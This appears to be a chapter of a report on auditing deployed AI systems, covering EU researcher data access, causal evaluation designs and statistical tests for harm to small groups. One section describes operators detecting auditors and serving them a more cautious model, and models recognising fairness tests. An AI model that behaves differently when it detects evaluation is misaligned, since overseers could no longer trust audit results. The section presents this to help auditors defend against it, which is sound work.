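Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right of access to data from platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU population, about 45 million people, use each month. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two routes. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data. Under Article 40(4), they ask a national regulator to vet them and request internal data on their behalf.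 They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and show that they need it to study a "systemic risk" in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán decides most cases because most of the companies have their EU base in Ireland.

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were among the first to apply for internal data when the portal opened on 28 October 2025. They wanted TikTok records on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected their application on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that it failed five of seven criteria. They had not sufficiently justified the amount of data or the period, and their proof of university employment was in the wrong language. They accept much of the blame and advise researchers to prepare an application as a legal case,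 with help from university lawyers and security staff. The need for such help favours large universities over small ones, and a community group without a research organisation cannot apply.

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

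Access to public data has progressed further but is uneven, because companies disagree about what counts as public. The European Commission has fined X for breaking the Act. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out.

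The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers could now, in principle, use Article 40 to request ChatGPT's rates of misbehaviour by language, which OpenAI's published forecasts do not include. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search functions, so OpenAI might contest requests about other uses. Article 40 does not cover a welfare department's fraud model or a hiring vendor's software, because neither is a very large platform.

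### Can an operator behave better for auditors?

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the scandal as a warning about AI benchmarks. An AI system's operator could similarly recognise an auditor's account, network address or long series of near-identical questions, and send those requests to a more cautious model.

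An audit can mislead even when everyone acts in good faith. Researchers often test a model through its programming interface, while the public uses an app with different instructions, filters and settings. The model may also recognise a test without being told. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models also ranked all four candidates equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications, the models gave that explanation unprompted only 2% of the time.

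Auditors can reduce the risk by using ordinary accounts and not announcing the test. They can also compare their results with data donated by users. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 20 of 1,000 test conversations and 60 of 1,000 donated ones. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, but donors may ask riskier questions. Auditors can check this by resubmitting the donors' questions from a test account. If the rate stays at 2%, the chatbot is treating the two kinds of account differently, or it has changed since the donors used it.

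Logs of real use are stronger evidence as long as the auditor chooses the sample, because an operator that chooses which records to hand over can make a system look better without changing it. A court or regulator can order the operator to preserve the logs before the operator knows which cases the auditor will examine. Inspecting the code can reveal a rule that singles out auditors, but the auditor also needs proof that the public is using the same version.

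### Where the samples come from

With all these methods, outsiders learn most about the places where they use them. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), a systematic review of audits of online platforms, found that 84% of the audits used Western samples and 65% of their authors worked at Western institutions. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments of deployed systems published over the past decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. By comparison, Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms.

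Results from Western samples may not apply elsewhere. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite three audits of commercial face and speech recognition in India, all of which found much lower performance than on Western benchmarks. The speech audit also showed that poor labels can distort the results, so an auditor who uses the same test in a new country may first need people who know the local accents to check the transcripts.

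## How can the system's own effect be separated from other causes?

An audit may find that patients flagged by a hospital tool die more often than others, or that fraud fell after a benefits office bought new software. Neither finding shows that the system caused the difference. Showing that requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the system and can't be observed directly.

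Suppose a hospital tool alerts staff to patients who may deteriorate. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with an alert and one without, but the hospital sees only one.

| Patient | Alert? | Outcome with an alert | Outcome without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Intensive care | Intensive care (unseen) |
| 2 | Yes | Recovers on the ward | Intensive care (unseen) |
| 3 | No | Recovers on the ward (unseen) | Recovers on the ward |
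| 4 | No | Recovers on the ward (unseen) | Recovers on the ward |

The alert keeps patient 2 out of intensive care and changes nothing for the others. If *Y*(1) is a patient's outcome with an alert and *Y*(0) the outcome without one, the effect is the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). With intensive care counted as 1 and recovery as 0, the effect is −0.25. But in the hospital's records, half of the patients with alerts went to intensive care and none of the others did, a difference of +0.5. The tool looks harmful because the alerts went to the sickest patients.

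### Before and after

Many organisations compare their results before and after they introduce a system. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, warn that results may differ between the two periods for other reasons. Suppose a hospital's death rate was 5.0%, 4.6% and 4.2% in the three years before it bought a tool, and 4.0% in the year after. The rate fell by 0.2 percentage points, but it would have fallen to 3.8% if the earlier trend had continued, so the tool may have made things worse. Comparing results with a projection of the earlier trend is called an interrupted time series analysis. It assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed when the tool arrived.

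An evaluation with a comparison group rests on a weaker assumption. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, describes an evaluation by Verma and colleagues in which deaths appeared to fall after a hospital introduced its system. When the researchers added a comparison group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

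A small pilot does not separate the system's effect from other causes either. Wilder and Zhou recommend using pilots to find practical faults rather than to measure effectiveness. Amsterdam's welfare pilot, for instance, provided no caseworkers' decisions to compare with the model's.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the system, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. The comparison is fair if they record outcomes in the same way for both groups and one group's treatment does not affect the other.

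*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent the highest-risk ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists look for cancers.

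| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of cancers found at screening (detection rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection rates was statistically significant. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more.

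The researchers set out to show that AI was not much worse than two radiologists, and set the limit in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just within that limit. The trial is good evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' reading without a large rise in missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces the number missed.

Interval cancers are so rare that the comparison rests on about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rare rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs roughly

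*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With rates of 0.00155 and 0.00176, *n* is about 590,000. The trial would have needed almost 1.2 million women, 11 times as many as it had.

The detection rate is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of benefit. The published figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. If the extra 80 or so would all otherwise have become interval cancers, the number of interval cancers should have fallen by about 80, but it fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Finding them early may still save lives, but showing that would require comparing deaths, which are even rarer than interval cancers.

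Gommers and colleagues report detection rates by age, breast density and cancer type, but not by ethnic group. A group that made up 5% of participants would have had only about nine interval cancers in the whole trial, far too few for a separate comparison.

### Introducing a system in stages

Organisations often introduce a system in some places before others, which gives evaluators a comparison group without a formal trial. The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

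effect = change where the system arrived − change where it had not yet arrived

In 2023 the petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool that drafts petitions, 11 weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay to measure the tool's effect. If the share of petitions that drew a comment had fallen by 4 percentage points in the first three countries and by 1.5 in Australia, the estimated effect would be the difference, −2.5 percentage points.

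The method assumes that all four countries would have changed by the same amount without the tool, an assumption known as parallel trends. Corpus and colleagues found that the countries had changed in parallel before the tool arrived, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it. Adding New Zealand and India as comparison countries gave similar results.

The tool added about 54 words to the median petition, which was 110 words long without it, and independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). A large increase in that share is therefore unlikely, and the tool may not have affected it.

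Comparing the same writers before and after the tool arrived would have suggested clearer damage. Among people who wrote one petition before and one after, the share of petitions that drew a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. But second petitions also tended to do worse among people who had the tool both times or neither time. Corpus and colleagues attribute this general decline to regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

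Estimating the effect takes more care when places get the system on many different dates. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025) explains that the standard regression can mislead when effects differ between places or over time. One reason is that it compares places that get the system later with places that already have it. If the effect is still growing in the early places, the later places seem to gain less than they do. Newer methods avoid such comparisons.

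Operators rarely choose at random which sites get a system first, but they can. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a trial in which four Korean hospitals started using an alert in random order between April 2025 and March 2026. The researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027. With only four hospitals, the early and late starters could still be quite different by chance.

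### People on either side of a cutoff

If a tool sends an alert when a patient's score reaches 60, patients who score 59 and 61 should be similar except for the alert. A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below such a cutoff. It assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff and that nobody can move a score across it, as a nurse might by repeating a measurement.

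*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the basic design also assumes that the score determines the treatment, whereas many scores only inform a human decision. Statisticians call the version of the design for such cases "fuzzy". Suppose staff visit 40% of families just above a cutoff and 10% of those just below it, and harm is 3 percentage points lower just above the cutoff. If the score affects families only through visits, each extra visit reduces the risk of harm by 3 / (0.4 − 0.1), or 10 percentage points, on average.

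The nursing review reports that Gallo and colleagues used a cutoff design to study a hospital deterioration alert, and estimated that fewer patients near the threshold needed an escalation of care. The result applies only to those patients, and the sickest patients, who are far above the threshold, might gain more or less from an alert.

Cutoff designs can also test whether accurate predictions do any good. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of data from a system that scores students' risk of dropping out, and argue that structural conditions determine who drops out. In the 2025 version, Perdomo and colleagues question how much individual predictions add where inequality drives outcomes, even if the predictions are accurate and effective help exists.

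### Outcomes known only for some people

All these designs need reliable outcomes, but many operators know the outcome only for people they chose to investigate, admit or treat, a problem called selective labels. Suppose 4% of people in each of two groups, A and B, commit fraud. An office investigates 20% of group A and 5% of group B, chosen at random within each group, and every investigation reaches the correct conclusion.

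| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who commit fraud | 400 | 400 |
| People investigated | 2,000 | 500 |
| Fraud found | 80 | 20 |
| Fraud found, as a share of the group | 0.8% | 0.2% |

In the records, group A looks four times as dishonest as the other group. Dividing the fraud found by the number of investigations gives the correct rate of 4% for both groups, but only because the office chose people at random. Real investigators pick suspicious cases, and may need stronger grounds for suspicion in one group than in the other. The office could instead check 1,000 randomly chosen people from each group. It would expect to find about 40 cases in each, enough to estimate each rate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

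This problem remains even in a trial that randomises access to the tool, because the tool may change whom the office investigates. The trial needs an outcome that the tool's decisions do not determine.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial at a US child protection agency, where social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In a sample of 4,681, they could consult a risk score for a randomly chosen set of families. Counting confirmed abuse would have revealed little about the roughly 70% of reports that nobody investigated, so the researchers used hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency visits them. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated about the same share of reports in both groups.

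Grimon and Mills also found that gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were about half as large with the tool, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Hospital records also miss injuries that nobody takes to a hospital.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

A prediction can alter the outcome it predicts, an effect called feedback. Suppose the fraud office divides next year's 2,500 investigations in proportion to the fraud it has found. The records show 80 cases in group A and 20 in group B, so group A again gets 2,000 investigations and group B gets 500. Investigators again find 80 cases in group A and 20 in group B. The records will seem to confirm the model every year, although the two groups commit fraud at the same rate.

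Feedback can also make a useful model look wrong. If a model flags a hospital patient as likely to die and the treatment that follows saves her, her record makes the prediction look like a false alarm. A new model trained on such records may learn that patients like her are at low risk. A randomised trial can still measure the benefit of the alerts, because it compares patients' outcomes with and without them instead of checking whether each prediction came true.

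Cutoff designs are more vulnerable. Hospitals may score a patient many times, and some researchers use the highest score of the stay to decide who was near the cutoff. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, because an early alert changes the patient's care and therefore the later scores. For example, a patient whose first score is just above the cutoff might have become much sicker without treatment. If the alert leads to treatment that keeps later scores down, the patient's highest score stays just above the cutoff. The researcher then compares this patient with patients just below the cutoff, who were never going to become that sick.

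In Hait's worked example, 35% of patients just below the cutoff have the bad outcome. Among patients just above the cutoff, 36% have it with an alert, and 40% would have had it without one. The alert lowers their risk by 4 percentage points, but comparing the two groups shows a 1-point increase. More patients or a narrower band around the cutoff would not remove this error. A common check looks for a sudden change in the number of patients at the cutoff, but it would miss the error in this example because alerts raise some patients' later scores and lower others'. Using each patient's first score instead of their highest gives the right answer if early and late alerts have the same effect.

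### When one person's treatment affects another

Interference occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Suppose 200 people compete for 100 jobs, and a trial gives half of them an AI tool for writing applications. If 60 people with the tool and 40 without it find work, the trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But the tool has created no jobs, so 100 people would find work whether everyone had it or no one did.

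One remedy is to randomise whole groups, such as towns, schools or hospitals, so that most of the interference between people happens within a group. Because petition writers and readers influence one another, Corpus and colleagues took a similar approach and measured Change.org's effect on whole countries.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics rather than their 9,691 patients. A clinician who learned something from the assistant while treating one patient would probably still use it with the next. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the trial's planners assumed that every 9,000 patients would provide only as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

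Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the assistant group and under 9% of the others. Clinicians in the same building could also share what they had learned, which would make the assistant's effect look smaller than it was.

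When one person decides many cases, a prediction shown in one case can affect the decision in another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from a trial of risk scores for defendants awaiting trial to simulate judges whose response depends on how many "high risk" predictions they have already seen. For example, a judge might act on 70% of such predictions when they are rare and 50% when they are common. A trial that shows scores in half of the cases would then overstate the effect of showing them in every case. In the simulations, the estimated effect for non-white women was especially sensitive to the trial's design, while the estimate for white men changed least. Assigning whole courts or judges to use the scores in every case or in none would come closer to normal use.

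### What a trial reveals about the next version

The Swedish trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its results on interval cancers in January 2026. The trial used Transpara 1.7, and by the time those results were published, the software's maker had released version 2.1. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018.

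| Examinations given the highest risk score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers that radiologists had found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The new version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had already found, but no better at recognising those they had missed. The figure for interval cancers was almost unchanged, although 23 of the 200 cancers moved up to the highest score and 24 dropped below it. In the Swedish trial, that score determined whether a second radiologist read the images.

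Such a replay is quick and can reveal that an update has made the system worse, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores or how many women they would recall for tests. Evaluators could reasonably rely on the old trial for small updates that pass a replay, and run a new trial when an update changes what staff see or do.

That approach is harder to apply to language models, which can change much more between versions. The Kenyan trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such assistants can do. A hospital could keep a small, randomly chosen comparison group after each update, but this would still miss rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

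### Is it right to randomise?

Critics object that a trial either withholds a helpful system from some people or exposes others to a harmful one. The usual reply is that a trial is acceptable while experts are genuinely unsure which option is better, a condition called equipoise. Giving an untested system to everyone exposes more people to possible harm and makes that harm harder to detect.

Staggered introduction eventually gives everyone the system, which may seem fairer. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the plan for a trial in 13 health centres, defends the design for cases where people expect an innovation to help and withholding it would be contentious. But the design commits the organisers, before they know whether the system works, to giving it to everyone, so they should agree in advance what results would make them stop.

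Consent and independent oversight address some of the remaining concerns. In the Kenyan trial, patients and clinicians gave written consent, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Consent is harder to obtain in child protection, because families often never learn that someone reported them if the agency decides not to investigate.

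Researchers can also randomise advice instead of decisions. In the child-protection trial, social workers could ignore the algorithm's score when deciding whom to investigate. Grimon and Mills judged that a trial in which the algorithm decided alone would be legally and practically impossible. They could therefore estimate only indirectly how it would have performed without people.

Not every system needs a trial. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that the evaluation should match the risk, with pilots and randomised trials among the options. Equipoise, meaning uncertainty about whether a system is better than the alternative, also does not address the objections of people who oppose a system even if it works, as Amsterdam's welfare recipients did.

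## How can harm to a small group be detected?

An audit or trial that covers thousands of people may include only a few dozen from a small community. Suppose an employer's tool selects 58% of 1,000 majority applicants, and its true selection rate for minority applicants is 44%. The impact ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. This year there are only 30 minority applicants, and the employer has recorded every applicant's group.

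### Why a standard test misses the disparity

The tool selects about 57.6% of all applicants, so the expected result of the z-test used in the pymetrics audit is

*z* = (0.58 − 0.44) / √(0.576 × 0.424 × (1/1,000 + 1/30)) ≈ 1.5

The actual *z* depends on which 30 people apply, and it reaches 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance, about one time in three. This probability of detecting a real disparity is the test's statistical power.

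| Minority applicants | Expected *z* | Power |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 60 | 2.1 | 57% |
| 110 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 200 | 3.6 | 95% |

Evaluators often aim for 80% power, which here requires about 110 minority applicants. Adding more majority applicants barely helps. With a million of them and 30 minority applicants, the expected *z* would still be below 1.6.

The pymetrics audit also required the observed impact ratio to be below 0.8. The true ratio here is just below that limit, so a sample of 110 would meet both conditions about 69% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 380 minority applicants.

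Some groups are too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this the "no-power" zone. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before rejecting all of them is statistically significant. Even under equal treatment, all 35 would be rejected about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵).

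The choice of test matters too. In simulations of 500 people for *FairTree* (2026), one test had high power even when the minority made up only 20% of the sample, while another had low power whatever the minority's share.

### What to report instead of "no significant difference"

Suppose the tool selects 13 of the 30 minority applicants, or 43%. Then *z* is 1.6, and an auditor might report no significant difference. Confidence intervals are more informative. The 95% interval for the minority's selection rate runs from 33 percentage points below the majority's to 3 points above it, and the interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.13. The data are consistent with equal treatment, but also with a tool that selects minority applicants half as often as majority applicants.

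Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit may find no disparity for at least three reasons. There may be none, the auditor may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small. They tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients with 16 diseases, divided into groups by 15 characteristics such as income and insurance. The size of a characteristic's disparity had a correlation of 0.56 with how often that characteristic produced significant results. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each disparity by the smallest one the test could reliably detect. Auditors should therefore report the smallest detectable disparity alongside their results. With 30 minority applicants and 80% power, it is about 25 percentage points.

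Ferrara and colleagues use Bayesian statistics for small groups. Before seeing the data, the auditor sets a prior, which is a distribution of plausible selection rates, and then updates it with the results. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, 13 selections out of 30 give a probability of about 95% that the tool's true selection rate is lower for the minority, and about 62% that the impact ratio is below 0.8. Both figures depend on the prior, but an employer learns more from them than from "not significant".

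The auditor still has to decide what to conclude when the data are unclear. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two rules. An "optimist" presumes a system is fair until the data show that it falls below a minimum standard for some group, while a "pessimist" presumes it is unfair until the data show that it meets the standard for every group.

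Suppose the minority's selection rate must be at least 46.4%, four-fifths of the majority's. Using one-sided 95% limits, the minority's true rate could be as low as 28% or as high as 58%. The tool passes the optimist's test because the upper limit is above the standard, and fails the pessimist's test because the lower limit is below it. But with only 30 minority applicants, a tool that treated both groups equally would also fail the pessimist's test about two-thirds of the time.

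The optimist's rule rewards operators for knowing little about small groups, while the pessimist's rule gives them a reason to collect more data. The pessimist's rule seems better when a missed harm would be serious and the operator could obtain the data. But for a community that will never have 100 applicants, that rule could exclude every tool, including one fairer than the recruiters it would replace.

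*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a disparity that chance cannot explain. Here the score would be zero, because the confidence interval includes a gap of zero. Such a score is useful when training a model, which might otherwise lose accuracy by correcting random differences. In a published audit, however, a zero could make a group with too little data look like one the tool treats equally.

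### False alarms when auditors test many groups

The more comparisons an auditor makes, the more likely at least one is to show harm that isn't there. If the auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and the system is fair in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor flags. It uses each comparison's *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups had equal chances. To apply it to ten workplaces, with a limit of 5%:

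1. Rank the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit of its rank × 0.05 / 10.
3. Find the lowest-ranked row in the table whose *p*-value is within its limit.
4. Flag that workplace and every one above it.

| Rank | *p*-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
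| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |

The other four *p*-values are above 0.2. The auditor flags the first four workplaces, including the third, even though its *p*-value is above its own limit. Without the correction, the auditor would have flagged six. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of flagged results should be false alarms.

This protection makes real harms easier to miss. If the hiring disparity were the only real one among 20 comparisons, its *p*-value would usually have to be below 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, to count as significant. Power would fall from 80% to about 42% with 110 minority applicants, and from 33% to about 7% with 30. In the pymetrics audit, Bommasani and colleagues found that the correction reduced the number of positions flagged for Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6. Some of the other 40 positions were probably false alarms, but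 nobody can tell which.

Auditors can limit the loss of statistical power by choosing a few main comparisons in advance. They can also treat results that haven't been corrected for multiple comparisons as leads, and test them again on new applicants. Retesting seems sensible when it requires few resources, because a needless inquiry then does less damage than a missed harm.

### Combinations of attributes

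A system can look fair by sex and by ethnicity but still disadvantage a particular combination of the two. In this invented example, the four groups are the same size and the percentages are selection rates.

| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 48% | 68% | 58% |
| Women | 68% | 48% | 58% |
| All | 58% | 58% | 58% |

An audit of gender alone or minority status alone would find no gap, yet minority women have an impact ratio of 0.71 compared with majority women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this problem "fairness gerrymandering", whether or not it is intentional.

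Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. With *n* yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten attributes produce 1,024. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities, which makes 2,592 subgroups. The employer's 1,030 applicants are too few to put even one person in each subgroup.

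An auditor cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect system is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong. They therefore have the auditor use protected attributes to define a large but limited collection of subgroups, then search it for the worst violation. In effect, the auditor trains a model to find a group that the system treats differently.

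Kearns and colleagues prove that no efficient method is likely to succeed at this search in every case, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. Using a real dataset about communities and crime, they trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large number of subgroups, defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected attributes.

A system passes their test if, for every subgroup in the collection,

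subgroup's share of the population × gap from the overall rate ≤ *γ*

where *γ* is a limit that the auditor chooses. The 30 minority applicants make up 2.9% of the total, and their true selection rate is 13.6 percentage points below the overall rate. The product is only 0.004. If *γ* were 0.02, the tool could reject all 30 and still pass.

Himmelreich and colleagues object that weighting a group's disparity by its share of the data lowers the standard for the people whom fairness rules are supposed to protect. It also discourages collecting data on a group, because the group's disparity counts for more as its share grows. The weighting does reflect a real limit, since nobody can reliably estimate rates for thousands of tiny groups. But when a system passes the test, that should not reassure members of groups too small for reliable estimates.

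Multicalibration is a similar idea for systems that predict probabilities. A multicalibrated predictor is approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a chosen collection, so in each subgroup, about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying a loan do repay it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), by Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, proves that such a predictor exists for any collection of large subgroups and need be only slightly more complex than the description of those subgroups. The guarantee does not cover very small groups. A calibrated predictor can also have different false positive rates for different groups, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

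### Borrowing from larger groups

In partial pooling, an auditor combines a small group's own result with results from similar groups. The less data the group has, the more its estimate moves towards the average:

estimate = *w* × group's own rate + (1 − *w*) × average rate

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of true rates between groups, and *σ* is the standard error of this group's own rate.

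Suppose the employer uses similar tools for many jobs. On average the tools select 55% of minority applicants, and the true rate varies between jobs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For the job with 30 minority applicants, the observed rate is 43.3% and its standard error is about 9 points. The weight *w* is therefore 25 / (25 + 82), or 0.23, and the pooled estimate is 52.3%, which raises the estimated impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.90.

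If this job is typical, the pooled estimate is probably closer to the truth than 43.3%. Pooling should also reduce the average error across all the jobs. But this job's true rate is 44%, so pooling has hidden a real harm. Pooling's errors are largest for unusual jobs, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find.

Ferrara and colleagues let historical results shape the prior, which carries the same danger. An auditor can reduce that danger by pooling only jobs that share a model or a likely cause of bias, and by publishing the raw rate beside the pooled one. With 300 minority applicants and an observed rate of 44%, *w* would be about 0.75, so the group's own data would largely determine the estimate.

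### Checking repeatedly over time

An employer with 30 minority applicants a year could also combine several years of data, but it would need more than three years to reach 80% power. By then the tool or the labour market may have changed.

An auditor also cannot simply run an ordinary test every month and stop at the first significant result. With ten equally spaced checks of accumulating data, a fair system has about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm, compared with 5% for a single check. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance.

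Sequential tests let auditors check as often as they like. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains one kind as a series of bets against a hypothesis. The bets are fair if the hypothesis is true, so a large win is evidence against it.

Suppose an auditor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the tool selects 58% of minority applicants. To bet on 44% instead, the auditor updates the stake after each decision:

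- If the tool selects the applicant, multiply it by 0.44 / 0.58, or 0.76.
- If the tool rejects the applicant, multiply it by 0.56 / 0.42, or 1.33.

If the true rate is 58%, the expected multiplier is 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks it (Ville's inequality). After 13 selections and 17 rejections, the stake is $3.67, which is some evidence of a disparity but not enough for an alarm. If the true rate is 44%, the stake reaches $20 after about 80 applicants on average, although it could take much longer.

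A bet on 44% works poorly if the disparity is smaller. If the true rate were 55%, for example, the stake would tend to shrink. The auditor can spread the money across several possible rates, but detecting a small disparity still takes many applicants.

This example also assumes that the majority's rate stays at 58%. During a hiring freeze, both groups' rates might fall, and the auditor would mistake the freeze for bias. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) addresses a similar problem in credit scoring. Its test takes the number of defaults each month as given and checks whether the model's scores still distinguish risky loans as well as they should, so a general rise in defaults does not by itself trigger an alarm. A hiring audit could likewise compare minority and majority applicants within each month.

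Another method, CUSUM, adds up deviations from the expected level and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Roy and colleagues tried it on their synthetic patients. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random set of patients they had generated than on the disease. They conclude that a threshold tuned on one set of patients does not reliably work on another. A vendor that sets one threshold for every hospital could have the same problem, although synthetic data cannot show how often.

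### What Robot Laura's records support

Even a large sample can contain few of the cases needed for a comparison. When Eticas audited Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital alert tool, it had 2,874 records from one hospital in 2020, but its most striking comparison rests on 56 alerts, which are cases where the tool predicted a death. Eticas's full report, *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica* (2021), gives the underlying counts.

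| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 143 | 217 |
| Deaths | 20 | 12 |
| Alerts | 28 | 28 |
| Alerts for patients who died | 19 | 11 |
| Precision | 67.9% | 39.3% |
| Deaths without an alert | 1 | 1 |
| Survivors with an alert | 7.3% | 8.3% |

The gap in precision is 29 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 54. A z-test gives a *p*-value of 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives 0.06. The audit also compared other ages and other kinds of error, so the evidence for a gap specific to this age group is weak.

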